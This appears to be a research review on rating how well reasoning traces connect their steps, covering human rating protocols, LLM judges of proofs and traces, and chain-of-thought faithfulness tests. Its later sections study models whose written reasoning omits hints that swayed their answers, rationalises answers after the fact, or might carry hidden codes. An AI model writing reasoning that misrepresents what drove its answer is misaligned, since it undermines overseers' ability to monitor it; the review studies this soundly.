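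Some recent studies compare models' SOLO ratings with people's. In *Examining Students’ Code Comprehension with LLMs in Block- and Text-Based Programming* (Zhang, Earle-Randell and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and GPT-4o classified transcripts of 27 high-school students thinking aloud about code. Their agreement with human ratings was modest. It improved when the prompt included an example, but the models still had trouble separating neighbouring low levels. *Analyzing High School Students' Code Comprehension and Strategies Using SOLO Taxonomy*, a conference poster that seems to cover the same students, reports that models classified the higher levels accurately.

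In *An LLM-Based Framework for Simulating, Classifying, and Correcting Students’ Programming Knowledge*, Zhang, Meshram and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o classified every relational answer correctly but no multistructural ones. GPT-4o had also written the answers, and only one person checked them. The failure on multistructural answers could come from the model, from the definition of the category or from that person's reading of it. A second human rater would have helped to distinguish these causes.

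### A rating protocol

The following protocol for scoring integration draws on these studies, especially on Chu and colleagues' procedure.

1. Hide the model's name, the reference answer and any mark for correctness. Shuffle the traces, and give each rater only one trace per question. Someone who has just read the integrated tank trace can easily read its subtraction into the listed one.
2. Cover the submitted answer while raters mark which steps join the points that the solution needs. Then reveal it, and ask whether the trace states how those points produce it.
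3. Pilot the rubric on a small set of traces that includes borderline cases. Discuss the disagreements, revise the anchor examples and try again with new traces. Then freeze the instructions.
4. Have two people score each trace independently. If that costs too much, have them both score a sample large enough to contain plenty of lists.
5. Calculate agreement before the raters discuss anything. Publish the full table of counts, alpha with a confidence interval, and specific agreement for each level.
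6. Have a third person, who also can't see the model's name or the reference answer, settle the disagreements and record the reason for each one.

Blinding matters because a rater who knows that the answer, 16, is correct may assume that the steps before it lead there. Blinding won't be complete, since a model's style can reveal which model wrote the trace. In the tank traces, the answer is also part of the last sentence, so whoever prepares them has to cover half of that sentence in one trace and all of it in the other.

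Raters may still disagree often after a pilot. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three coders had three rounds of calibration on a scheme that allowed several labels per message. On about 285 messages, their labels still had an overlap of only 0.52, where 1 means identical labels. The paper attributes the low overlap to the scheme rather than the coders. Clear and colleagues revised their categories after seeing where raters disagreed, and required a single code per answer, but had not yet tested whether this helped. Agreement on the pilot traces can't show whether a revision helped, because the raters have already discussed those traces.

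Step 5 calls for figures for each level because averages can hide a weak category. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026) reports mean kappas between 0.852 and 0.963 across labels, but the annotators' lowest kappas were on rare labels. If a tenth of traces are lists, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 lists. Researchers can add extra traces they suspect are lists, but this changes chance agreement, so they should report how they chose the sample.

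### Agreeing on the wrong thing

High agreement shows that raters apply a rubric the same way, but the rubric may still fail to measure integration. If a rubric gave the top level, 4, to every trace containing the word "so", raters would agree perfectly, and both tank traces would get a 4.

Real scoring rules can have a milder version of this problem. In *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, a prompt that describes code piece by piece counts as relational if it also summarises the code's purpose. Clear and colleagues' raters also classed as relational an answer that went through the code line by line and ended by saying that it returns the sum of the numbers. This is reasonable when the question asks what the code does. But a reasoning trace normally ends with an answer to its question, so the same rule could class a list of steps as relational just because its last sentence is right. Kappas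 of about 0.8 for explanations of code are therefore weak evidence of how well raters would agree on whether a trace combines its steps.

For the school essays, two annotators had an alpha of 0.95 for overall quality and 0.84 for the quality of an essay's structure, while three annotators had an alpha of 0.58 for the relations between its claims. People can apparently agree that an essay is well structured while disagreeing about which claim supports which. Raters who score only their overall impression of integration could likewise reach a high alpha while disagreeing about how the steps connect. Tests on altered traces, like those suggested for the integration rubric, would show whether the scores depend on those connections.

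### Links that readers see differently

Some disagreements remain even when both raters have read carefully and understood the rubric. Consider this trace:

> Together the pumps add 20 litres a minute. The leak removes 5. So the tank fills in 16 minutes.

One rater could give it level 4 because "removes" implies subtracting the 5 from the 20, and the division is obvious. Another could give it level 3 because no sentence states the net gain or shows the division by it. The text lacks the integrated trace's phrase "of those", so the reader has to decide whether it connects the leak to the pumps' 20 litres or only makes the connection easy to see.

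In *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests*, the AI examiner asks the student to clarify when it is unsure whether an answer reaches the required level. Raters can't resolve doubts about a finished trace this way, because asking the model what it meant would produce new text, which might supply a connection that the original lacked.

When raters disagree about whether a trace connects its steps, adjudication gives it a single label, but any ambiguity in the trace remains. The adjudicator should therefore record why the raters disagreed. Correcting a rating improves the data when the rater missed a sentence. But if both raters read carefully and interpreted the link differently, the study should keep both ratings and report how often this happened. On such a trace, a language model that disagrees with the final label may agree with the other rater.

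Raters would probably agree more often if they counted a combination only when the trace includes the written calculation, but that rule would penalise terse experts.

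## Language models as judges of integration

Reading traces carefully takes people a long time, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. A judge's scores can look sensible on ordinary traces even if they don't depend on how the steps connect, because traces with well-connected steps tend to be good in other ways too. To find out what affects the scores, researchers damage a good trace in one known way and see whether its score drops. They also need the judge's scores for undamaged traces, since a judge that marks every trace as faulty will catch every damaged one.

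### One bad step

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) built tests of this kind from PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human labels for solution steps. It used 450 solutions to maths problems in which labellers had given every step +1 (correct and useful). The median solution had 13 steps. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The rewritten step was always between 30% and 90% of the way through the solution, so a judge could not succeed by checking only the first and last steps.

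Three judges did two tasks. In the first, the judge received one step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the second, it received the whole chain and identified the first step that did not follow, if any.

| Task | Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Bad steps noticed | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step | Good steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
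| Whole chain | Damaged chains flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole chain | Bad step located exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole chain | Perfect chains flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged the most bad steps in the first task, but it also flagged almost three in ten good ones. In the second task, all three judges flagged so many perfect chains that a flag was only weak evidence of damage. If half the chains in a batch were damaged, only about 62% of GPT-4.1's flags and 70% of o4-mini's would be on damaged chains. Some of the flags on chains labelled perfect may be right, since human labellers miss errors too, but probably fewer than half are.

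The bad steps that o4-mini accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught, and more procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". This suggests it may judge integration poorly, because traces often state the connections between steps in words.

### Missing steps

A step that contradicts earlier steps is a failure of support. Mittal and Arike's other test comes closer to measuring integration. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each chain and asked the judges to score what was left for coverage on Emmons and colleagues' 0–4 scale. At the 70% level, a 13-step chain loses six steps.

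GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores. For those, it saw the original chain and a list of the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

With 70% of the middle steps missing, the judges still gave about 3 out of 4, a score meaning that most of the relevant steps are present. Their scores also ranked the chains poorly, and even with this many steps missing, the best correlation with the reference ranking was 0.33.

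GPT-4.1 served as both a judge and the reference, which is a weakness, and no person checked how far the scores should fall. This overlap does not seem to have helped it as a judge, since o4-mini's scores were closer to the reference at every level. The overlap also makes it possible to compare GPT-4.1's scores on the same scale. At 70% deletion, it gave 2.17 when it was shown what was missing and 2.95 when it was not.

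In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted one required step from worked solutions to school maths problems and had four small language models judge whether the answer followed. They passed 78% to 99% of the damaged solutions. They also passed nearly all the intact ones, and one judge answered "valid" for 148 of 150 damaged solutions, so some judges may hardly have been checking. The largest judge was more selective, rejecting 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact, but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones.

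Madiraju points out that passing these solutions can be defensible, because a reader can sometimes infer the deleted step from the rest. The judges were asked about sufficiency, and by that standard they should pass the listed tank trace too. To test whether a judge can recognise a list, researchers have to ask it whether the text itself combines the steps.

Judges have similar trouble outside mathematics. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on notes of medical consultations. They paired each flawed note with a clean version and measured how often a judge gave the flawed one the lower score, where guessing would give 0.50. Eight versions of a judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text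 for the judge to cite. A failure to combine facts could be even harder to notice, since the facts themselves are all still there. But these judges had to answer without reasoning first, so the figures may understate what the same model can do.

### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with experts on unaltered proofs written by models, whereas damage tests use artificial faults. Five models tried to prove 272 statements from ten areas of university mathematics. The 48 experts had PhD-level training and spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.9. Seven judge models then marked the same proofs.

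The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The judges' pass rates ranged from 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These errors largely cancel out, so its overall pass rate is close to the experts'. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them.

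According to Gonzalez and colleagues, language-model judges treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements", while experts follow the chain from the assumptions to the conclusion. In one case, a model asked to prove a result about minimum spanning trees (the links that connect a network with the lowest total weight) submitted an argument about an unrelated partition problem. The experts gave such proofs 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave this one 0.25 for being coherent in a different context. In another case, GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained why a construction could not work but still gave the proof 0.5.

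These are chosen examples, and 0.25 is still a clear fail. The judges also had to give each score before explaining it, so their explanations may not show how they arrived at the scores. But judges that credit coherent mathematics with no bearing on the question could also give a high score to a list of true statements.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave the judges a stricter rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and the researchers conclude that more detailed instructions have limited value. The comparison supports this less than it appears to, because the experts had marked with the more permissive rubric, so following the stricter one would not be expected to bring a judge's marks closer to theirs.

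Judges can be too harsh as well. In complex analysis, some marked proofs lower than the experts did, perhaps because experts accept standard steps that a proof leaves out. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes called a proof incomplete because it relied on a correct but unfamiliar theorem. A judge of integration could likewise underrate experts who write tersely.

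### Newer judges

Language models locate errors much more accurately in late-2026 results. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, needed a judge to find the first error in thousands of maths solutions and tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from ProcessBench. The model identified the exact step containing the first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and correctly found no error in 97 of 100 sound ones.

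That is a far lower rate of false alarms than in C²-Faith, but the newer model is only one of the differences. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a reference solution, and the errors were ones that models had made by themselves. The result also provides little evidence about how well a judge detects lists, because ProcessBench doesn't count a missing justification as an error if the solution is still valid. A judge could do very well on it while accepting every list that has a correct answer.

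Language models still have difficulty marking whole proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to make 48 flawed proofs with marks from 0 to 7. Two human experts agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison, which included Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.70 against the human marks, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best kappa was 0.53. The set of proofs is small, and the comparison does not include the strongest models available by the end of 2026.

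### Four tests aimed at integration

None of these studies isolates integration. The four tests below are proposals for doing so, and they include the two changes suggested earlier for checking the integration rubric. They start from a version of the listed tank trace that includes the missing combination:

> Pump A alone would fill the tank in 20 minutes. Pump B alone would fill it in 30 minutes. The leak would empty a full tank in 48 minutes. So each minute the tank gains 1/20 + 1/30 − 1/48 = 1/16 of its volume. The answer is 16 minutes.

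On the integration rubric, this trace is at level 4.

| Change | Right response from a judge |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the first three sentences, which do not depend on one another | Keep the trace at level 4 |
| Delete the sentence with the fractions | Lower it to level 2, without changing the scores for support and sufficiency |
| Add a true but irrelevant sentence, such as "A litre is 1,000 millilitres" | Keep it at level 4 |
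| Delete the fractions and add "similarly", "however" and "taking all of this into account" | Lower it to level 2, as if the linking words were not there |

The tests need to be used together, because a judge that gave every trace a 4 would pass the first and third, and one that marked down any altered trace could pass the second and fourth. Researchers should report both how often the level falls when it should and how often it changes when it should not.

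No study covered here has tested judges on shuffled traces, but two have shuffled traces for other purposes. *CRoS* (2026) splits a trace at line breaks and keeps only shuffles whose order differs enough from the original, as measured by a rank correlation. A test of integration must also keep each step after the steps it uses, since the trace would otherwise be incoherent. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that models could extract answers from traces with shuffled lines almost as well as from the originals. A capable judge might similarly put a scrambled argument back in order without detecting that it had done so.

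**Deleting the combining step.** Mittal and Arike deleted steps at random, and Madiraju deleted a required step but asked about sufficiency, so neither ran quite this test. A good control would be to delete a step of similar length that combines nothing, such as a final check.

One way to test a judge of integration is to add correct but irrelevant facts to a trace. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran a similar test in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, where they asked judges whether the final answer was right. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer when the irrelevant facts were added. If judges of integration react the same way, a low score could mean only that a trace contains a digression.

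**Adding empty linking words.** A limited search found no study that tested exactly whether adding empty linking words sways a judge. Tu and colleagues found that fluent reasoning can sway weaker judges. In their study, 23.2% of one model's answers to a set of factual questions were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it. Weaker judges therefore seem more likely to be swayed by empty linking words, though reasoning contains much more than linking words.

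Researchers also need to check that each change does what they intended. For their altered proof steps, Cornish and colleagues had three models judge whether the alteration had made each step invalid, and the models confirmed this for an average of 97.8% of 12,784 steps. Deletions are harder to get right because writers repeat themselves. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A long trace may likewise state its key combination two or three times, and deleting one of those statements should not lower the trace's level.

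### What improves a judge

Giving the judge a reference solution often helps. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, models generally agreed more closely with the experts when given a solution and a marking scheme, although some smaller models did worse. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a proof that a judge marked 7 out of 7 without this material. With it, the judge found a false inequality and gave the proof 1.

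Giving the judge a full solution could also make it worse at assessing integration, because the solution contains the combining step that a list of correct points lacks. A judge that has just read the subtraction in the solution may credit the trace with it even when the trace leaves it out. A list of the points that a solution must join, as in the integration rubric, carries less of this risk. Researchers could run the deletion test with and without the full solution to see whether the solution makes judges more lenient.

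Narrower questions have a less obvious effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a judge given only a step's premises caught many more errors but also rejected more good steps. In C²-Faith, the judges flagged 10% to 30% of good steps when they judged one step at a time, and 40% to 55% of perfect chains when they read the whole chain. These figures don't show that checking every step separately reduces false alarms, because a chain has many steps that could be wrongly flagged. If GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 11.4% of good steps and these errors were independent, it would flag at least one step in about 79% of perfect 13-step chains, compared with the 54.9% of perfect chains it flagged when reading them whole.

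Fox and colleagues provide the best evidence on a narrower question, whether model judges can find omissions in consultation notes. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation did not make their judges reliable at this. Having a model list the facts in the consultation, then check whether each one appeared in the note, helped more. The best of the original scoring judges, held to at most 10% false alarms, caught 8.3% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of clean ones. One version of the fact-listing method caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions.

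The same idea could work for integration. A judge would answer "Which sentence combines the leak with the pumps?" by copying a sentence from the tank trace or replying "none", rather than deciding whether the trace was missing anything. A program could confirm that the copied sentence was in the trace. Someone would still have to check that it combined the two, because a judge could copy a sentence that only claims to, such as "Taking all of this into account, the answer is 16 minutes".

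Asking several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated answers from one judge add little when its errors are correlated. Ospanov and colleagues improved weighted kappa by about 5% when they took the most common of 16 marks. Different models may complement one another better. Mittal and Arike estimate that their three judges together could flag more than 98% of the bad steps. But if one flag were enough to reject a step, the judges would also reject at least 29.6% of the good steps, the share that DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged on its own. A majority vote would avoid some false alarms but miss more bad steps.

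In another approach, Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7 before choosing one. The model then rated how fair the defences were, returning more often to the most promising marks. Compared with the best of three ordinary prompts and a majority vote, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at 0.66. The method also requires a reference solution.

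Judges should normally explain their reasons before giving a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that removing the explanation made judgements less consistent, especially those of weaker models, though a few of the strongest models were unaffected or became slightly more consistent. The benefit of consistency is limited, because a judge can consistently mistake a list of correct steps for connected reasoning.

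Even a stronger judge needs to be checked against people. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges were less biased by the order and length of responses, but still biased. A judge's errors can also depend on which model wrote the trace. In *GTBench* (2026), a judge and human experts marked proofs in graph theory. The judge passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs and the experts passed 81%, but the judge passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's and the experts 12%. The gap between the two models was therefore 14 percentage points smaller in the judge's results than in the experts'. A study that compares models should have people score a sample of traces from each one, because a judge that is accurate on one model's traces may score another's too highly.

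## Whether the written connections match the model's computation

A level on the integration rubric describes only the text of a trace. It doesn't show whether the model reached its answer through the connections in that text, since a trace can get a high level when the model didn't use them and a low level when it did.

| | The model combined the flows | The model did not combine them |
|---|---|---|
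| Integrated trace | It worked out the 16 as written | It recalled the 16 from its training data, then wrote a derivation to fit |
| Listed trace | It added the fractions internally and wrote down only the three times | It recalled or guessed the 16 |

A model could also combine the flows in one way and describe another, for example by adding fractions internally while writing about litres per minute. The text and the computation would then both connect their steps, but the written connections would misdescribe the computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a model can reach an answer without following the reasoning it wrote down.

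Researchers test whether the written connections match the model's computation by changing the trace, the question or the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) and seeing what else changes. They intervene because reading the trace more closely can't show whether the two match.

### Cutting short and corrupting the trace

The best-known early tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The tests used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences.

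In the first test, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of four sentences, the other three may be post-hoc, meaning the model wrote them after its conclusion was fixed. In the second test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model write the rest of the trace, and asked for the answer.

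The table shows some of the results. Sensitivity is roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake, averaged over all the points where they did so.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
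| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Having the full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three of the science sets, including ARC Easy. A trace can also influence the answer without improving it. The traces lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, and on LogiQA they changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

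One AQuA trace shows a model using a written step. In the question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%. Because 6% was not among the options, the model could not select it, and it chose 4.67%. The altered number changed the next step and then the answer, as the written connection implied.

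Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests of how a trace could help a model without accurately describing its computation. The model might use the extra text only as time to compute, so they replaced the trace with rows of dots. Accuracy was no higher than with no trace. The wording might also carry a hidden code, so they had a model paraphrase the trace, and performance stayed about the same. They treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof that a trace is faithful.

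These figures are dated because the model was not trained to reason at length, as current models are. The tests are still in use, however, and their results are still interpreted strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* says that if an answer stays the same when the written steps are cut or corrupted, this is evidence that the answer did not depend on them. The tank traces show that an unchanged answer is not enough to support that conclusion.

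### Removing steps from the tank traces

A researcher could cut off both tank traces just before the answer, alter one step and ask the model how long the tank takes to fill. The prompt would still include the question and its four numbers.

| Trace | Change | Answer if the model relies on the remaining steps | Answer from the question or from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Delete "Together the pumps add 20 litres a minute" | 16 | 16 |
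| Integrated | Change the net gain from 15 to 10 | 24 | 16 |
| Listed | Delete the 48 minutes | 12, unless the model takes the leak from the question | 16 |
| Listed | Change the 48 minutes to 60 | 15 | 16 |

Deleting the 20 from the integrated trace can't show whether the model used it, because the 15 already reflects it. Deleting the 48 from the listed trace shows little more, since the model can get the leak's rate from the question. The model could therefore give 16 after every deletion, making both traces look unused even if it had relied on every step.

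Changing a number is more informative because different routes lead to different answers. If the integrated trace now leads the model to 24, the written net gain affected the answer. If the listed trace leads it to 15, the model combined the three written times, because 1/20 + 1/30 − 1/60 = 1/15. This would be good evidence that the model can integrate the steps, even though the text only lists them. Nwadike and colleagues recommend this kind of test, and here the researcher can also predict the new answer. A switch from 16 to some arbitrary number would show only that the change had disturbed the model.

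An answer of 16 after a change is harder to interpret. The model may have recalled the 16, recomputed it from the question, or detected the false number and corrected it. Correcting the number requires using the step and its relation to the others, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring it.

Even an answer of 24 is limited evidence about the original trace, where the text and anything the model remembered both pointed to 16. The change makes them conflict, and a model that follows the text when they conflict may not have needed it before.

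### Why a used step can look unused

Each of these problems comes from redundancy. When either of two routes is enough for the answer, blocking one leaves the other open:

answer = 16 if (the written 15 is available) or (the numbers in the question are available)

If a model can reach its answer from either of two sources, removing just one doesn't change the answer, so testing them one at a time makes it look as if neither mattered. Removing both shows that the model needed at least one, but not which one it originally used or whether it used both.

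Long traces are very redundant because models restate and check their results. If a trace gives the net gain in its third sentence and again in its tenth, deleting the third may have no effect, even though the model copied the tenth from it. Researchers could delete steps in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of steps. Ten steps have 45 pairs and 1,023 groups in all.

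Redundancy is another possible explanation for the differences Lanham and colleagues found between question sets. The model could answer 96% of the ARC Easy questions without a trace, so most cuts to the trace would have left its answers unchanged whether or not it normally used the text. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models were less sensitive to their traces on most tasks. Those models may not have used what they wrote, or they may more often have had another way to reach the answer.

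Removal can mislead in the other direction too. Without its first sentence, the integrated trace begins "The leak removes 5 of those", and a model might give a different answer because the text no longer makes sense. As a control, evaluators can delete a sentence that no later step uses. If that changes the answer just as often, the damage to the text is probably responsible.

### Planted hints

Hint tests check whether the trace mentions a known influence on the answer. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researcher then adds a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly had an effect, so a trace that doesn't mention it leaves out a cause of the answer.

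*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a subtler hint. The prompt began with easy questions in which a black square marked each correct option, and another marked one option in the real question. When models switched to the marked option, the best model without reasoning training mentioned the square 3% of the time, and three reasoning models mentioned it 17%, 25% and 35% of the time.

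Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that reasoning models often fail to acknowledge hints even in their long thinking traces. The measured rate depends partly on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge classified 69.7% of cases across all models as acknowledging the hint, while a method based partly on keywords classified 82.6% that way. The two methods differed most on hints that appeal to the user's opinion.

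Which text the researcher reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Some models acknowledged hints almost exclusively in their thinking traces. By a rough keyword count in *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93.0% of its thinking traces and in none of its answers. A study that graded only the final answers would therefore miss an influence that the models had usually acknowledged in their thinking. This is a serious limitation for closed models whose raw thinking traces are not public.

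Hint tests say little about integration itself. Suppose someone adds to the tank problem that a professor thinks the answer is 12 minutes, and the model writes this:

> Together the pumps add 20 litres a minute. Dividing 240 by 20 gives 12, so the tank fills in 12 minutes.

The trace doesn't mention the professor, so it fails the hint test. But its two steps are connected, and the model may have used both. The hint could explain why the model left out the leak, while the written division explains how it got 12.

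### Needed for the answer but not a full account

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A trace is unfaithful if it misrepresents the model's computation and incomplete if it leaves part of it out. Any short description of a computation over billions of numbers has to leave out a great deal.

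In the standard hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the relevant traces failed in every setting. Other tests were then applied to the failed traces. In one, replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. With two larger models, the highest figure was 72%. So a fair number of traces that didn't mention the hint still affected the answer.

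The paper also measures faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For one model given the professor hint, it reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it sounds, because if each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the measure would already be about 0.89, yet a reader who saw one trace would usually see no mention. When hints were hidden in formatting or in black squares, extra traces hardly raised the small models' scores.

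The most useful part of the study for separating "needed" from "complete" is a mediation analysis, which divides the hint's effect into two parts. Here p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect comes from keeping the old question and swapping in the trace the model wrote when given the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the hint. In the tank example, this would mean that the trace without the leak made a model more likely to answer 12 even when the question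 did not include the professor's remark.

However, the swapped-in text can state the answer. A model that reads "so the tank fills in 12 minutes" may repeat the 12 without using the division before it. The indirect effect therefore shows that the text influenced the answer, but not that the connections between its steps did. Repeating the analysis with every statement of the answer removed would better test those connections.

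It is also somewhat unclear which traces never mentioned the hint. The judge used to detect mentions agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same findings when they repeated the three-dots test, and a test that made models unlearn single steps, on traces containing none of the hint's words.

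### Resampling a single step

All the tests so far measure effects on the answer. To check the arrows in a dependency graph, researchers also need to know whether one step affected another. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to measure this. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten competition maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace per problem, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences each.

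Resampling returns to the point just before a sentence and lets the model continue from there 100 times. The researchers compare the resulting answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. They count only the runs in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning, since a paraphrase would test nothing:

importance = D(answers after a different sentence, answers after the original sentence)

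D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are the same.

Resampling avoids a weakness of cutting the trace short. If a model always writes a crucial step near the end, every earlier cut leads to a wrong answer, so the earlier steps look useless. Resampling lets the model continue to that step.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, so the answer is 19. The model at first worked towards 20, and its expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and accuracy rose sharply. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer at that point,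 the results did not show the importance of sentence 13.

Measured by resampling, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had the most influence across the 20 traces, and calculations had less. Resampling identifies the sentences where the reasoning could have gone another way, so necessary steps often score low. Once a model has decided to find the tank's net gain, it will almost always write the 20, the 15 and the 16 in some form. If resampling replaces "Together the pumps add 20 litres a minute" with a sentence about the leak, the model will probably add the pumps' rates one sentence later. The 20 would then have an importance near zero, although the 15 depends on it.

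Bogdan and colleagues also use resampling to link pairs of sentences, by measuring how much more often a later sentence appears when the earlier one is present. This captures the earlier sentence's total effect on the later one, including any effect that passes through sentences in between. In the integrated trace, it could link the 20 to the 16, although the text connects them only through the 15.

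### Masking a single step

Masking is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. A language model draws on earlier text through attention, which lets each new token take in information from previous ones. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed for the tokens of each later sentence. If blocking the sentence with the 20 strongly changes the predictions for "a net gain of 15", the later sentence presumably drew on the earlier one.

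In the base-16 problem, the strongest links found by masking match those a reader would draw from the text. Masking connected the decision to recheck the first answer with the later sentence identifying the conflict between 20 and 19, and connected that sentence with the return to the conflict near the end. It also connected the decimal value, 419,430, with the two places where the model checked it. However, these are the most striking links in a single trace.

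Masking and resampling agreed only loosely. Their scores for pairs of sentences were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. They also acknowledge that masking puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, and that their methods do not fully handle sentences with several causes that are each sufficient. For example, if the number 20 appears in two places, masking one may change very little.

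### Comparing measured influence with the text

Lee and colleagues compared written connections with measured ones most directly. They had already drawn arrows between steps in QwQ-32B's traces for competition maths problems, based on how the text connects the steps. They then calculated a masking score for pairs of steps and checked how well high scores predicted the arrows.

The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that ignores the model and links each step to the one, two or three steps just before it. Most of the agreement between masking and the text therefore seems to come from distance, since arrows in the text usually come from nearby steps and masking scores are usually higher for nearby steps.

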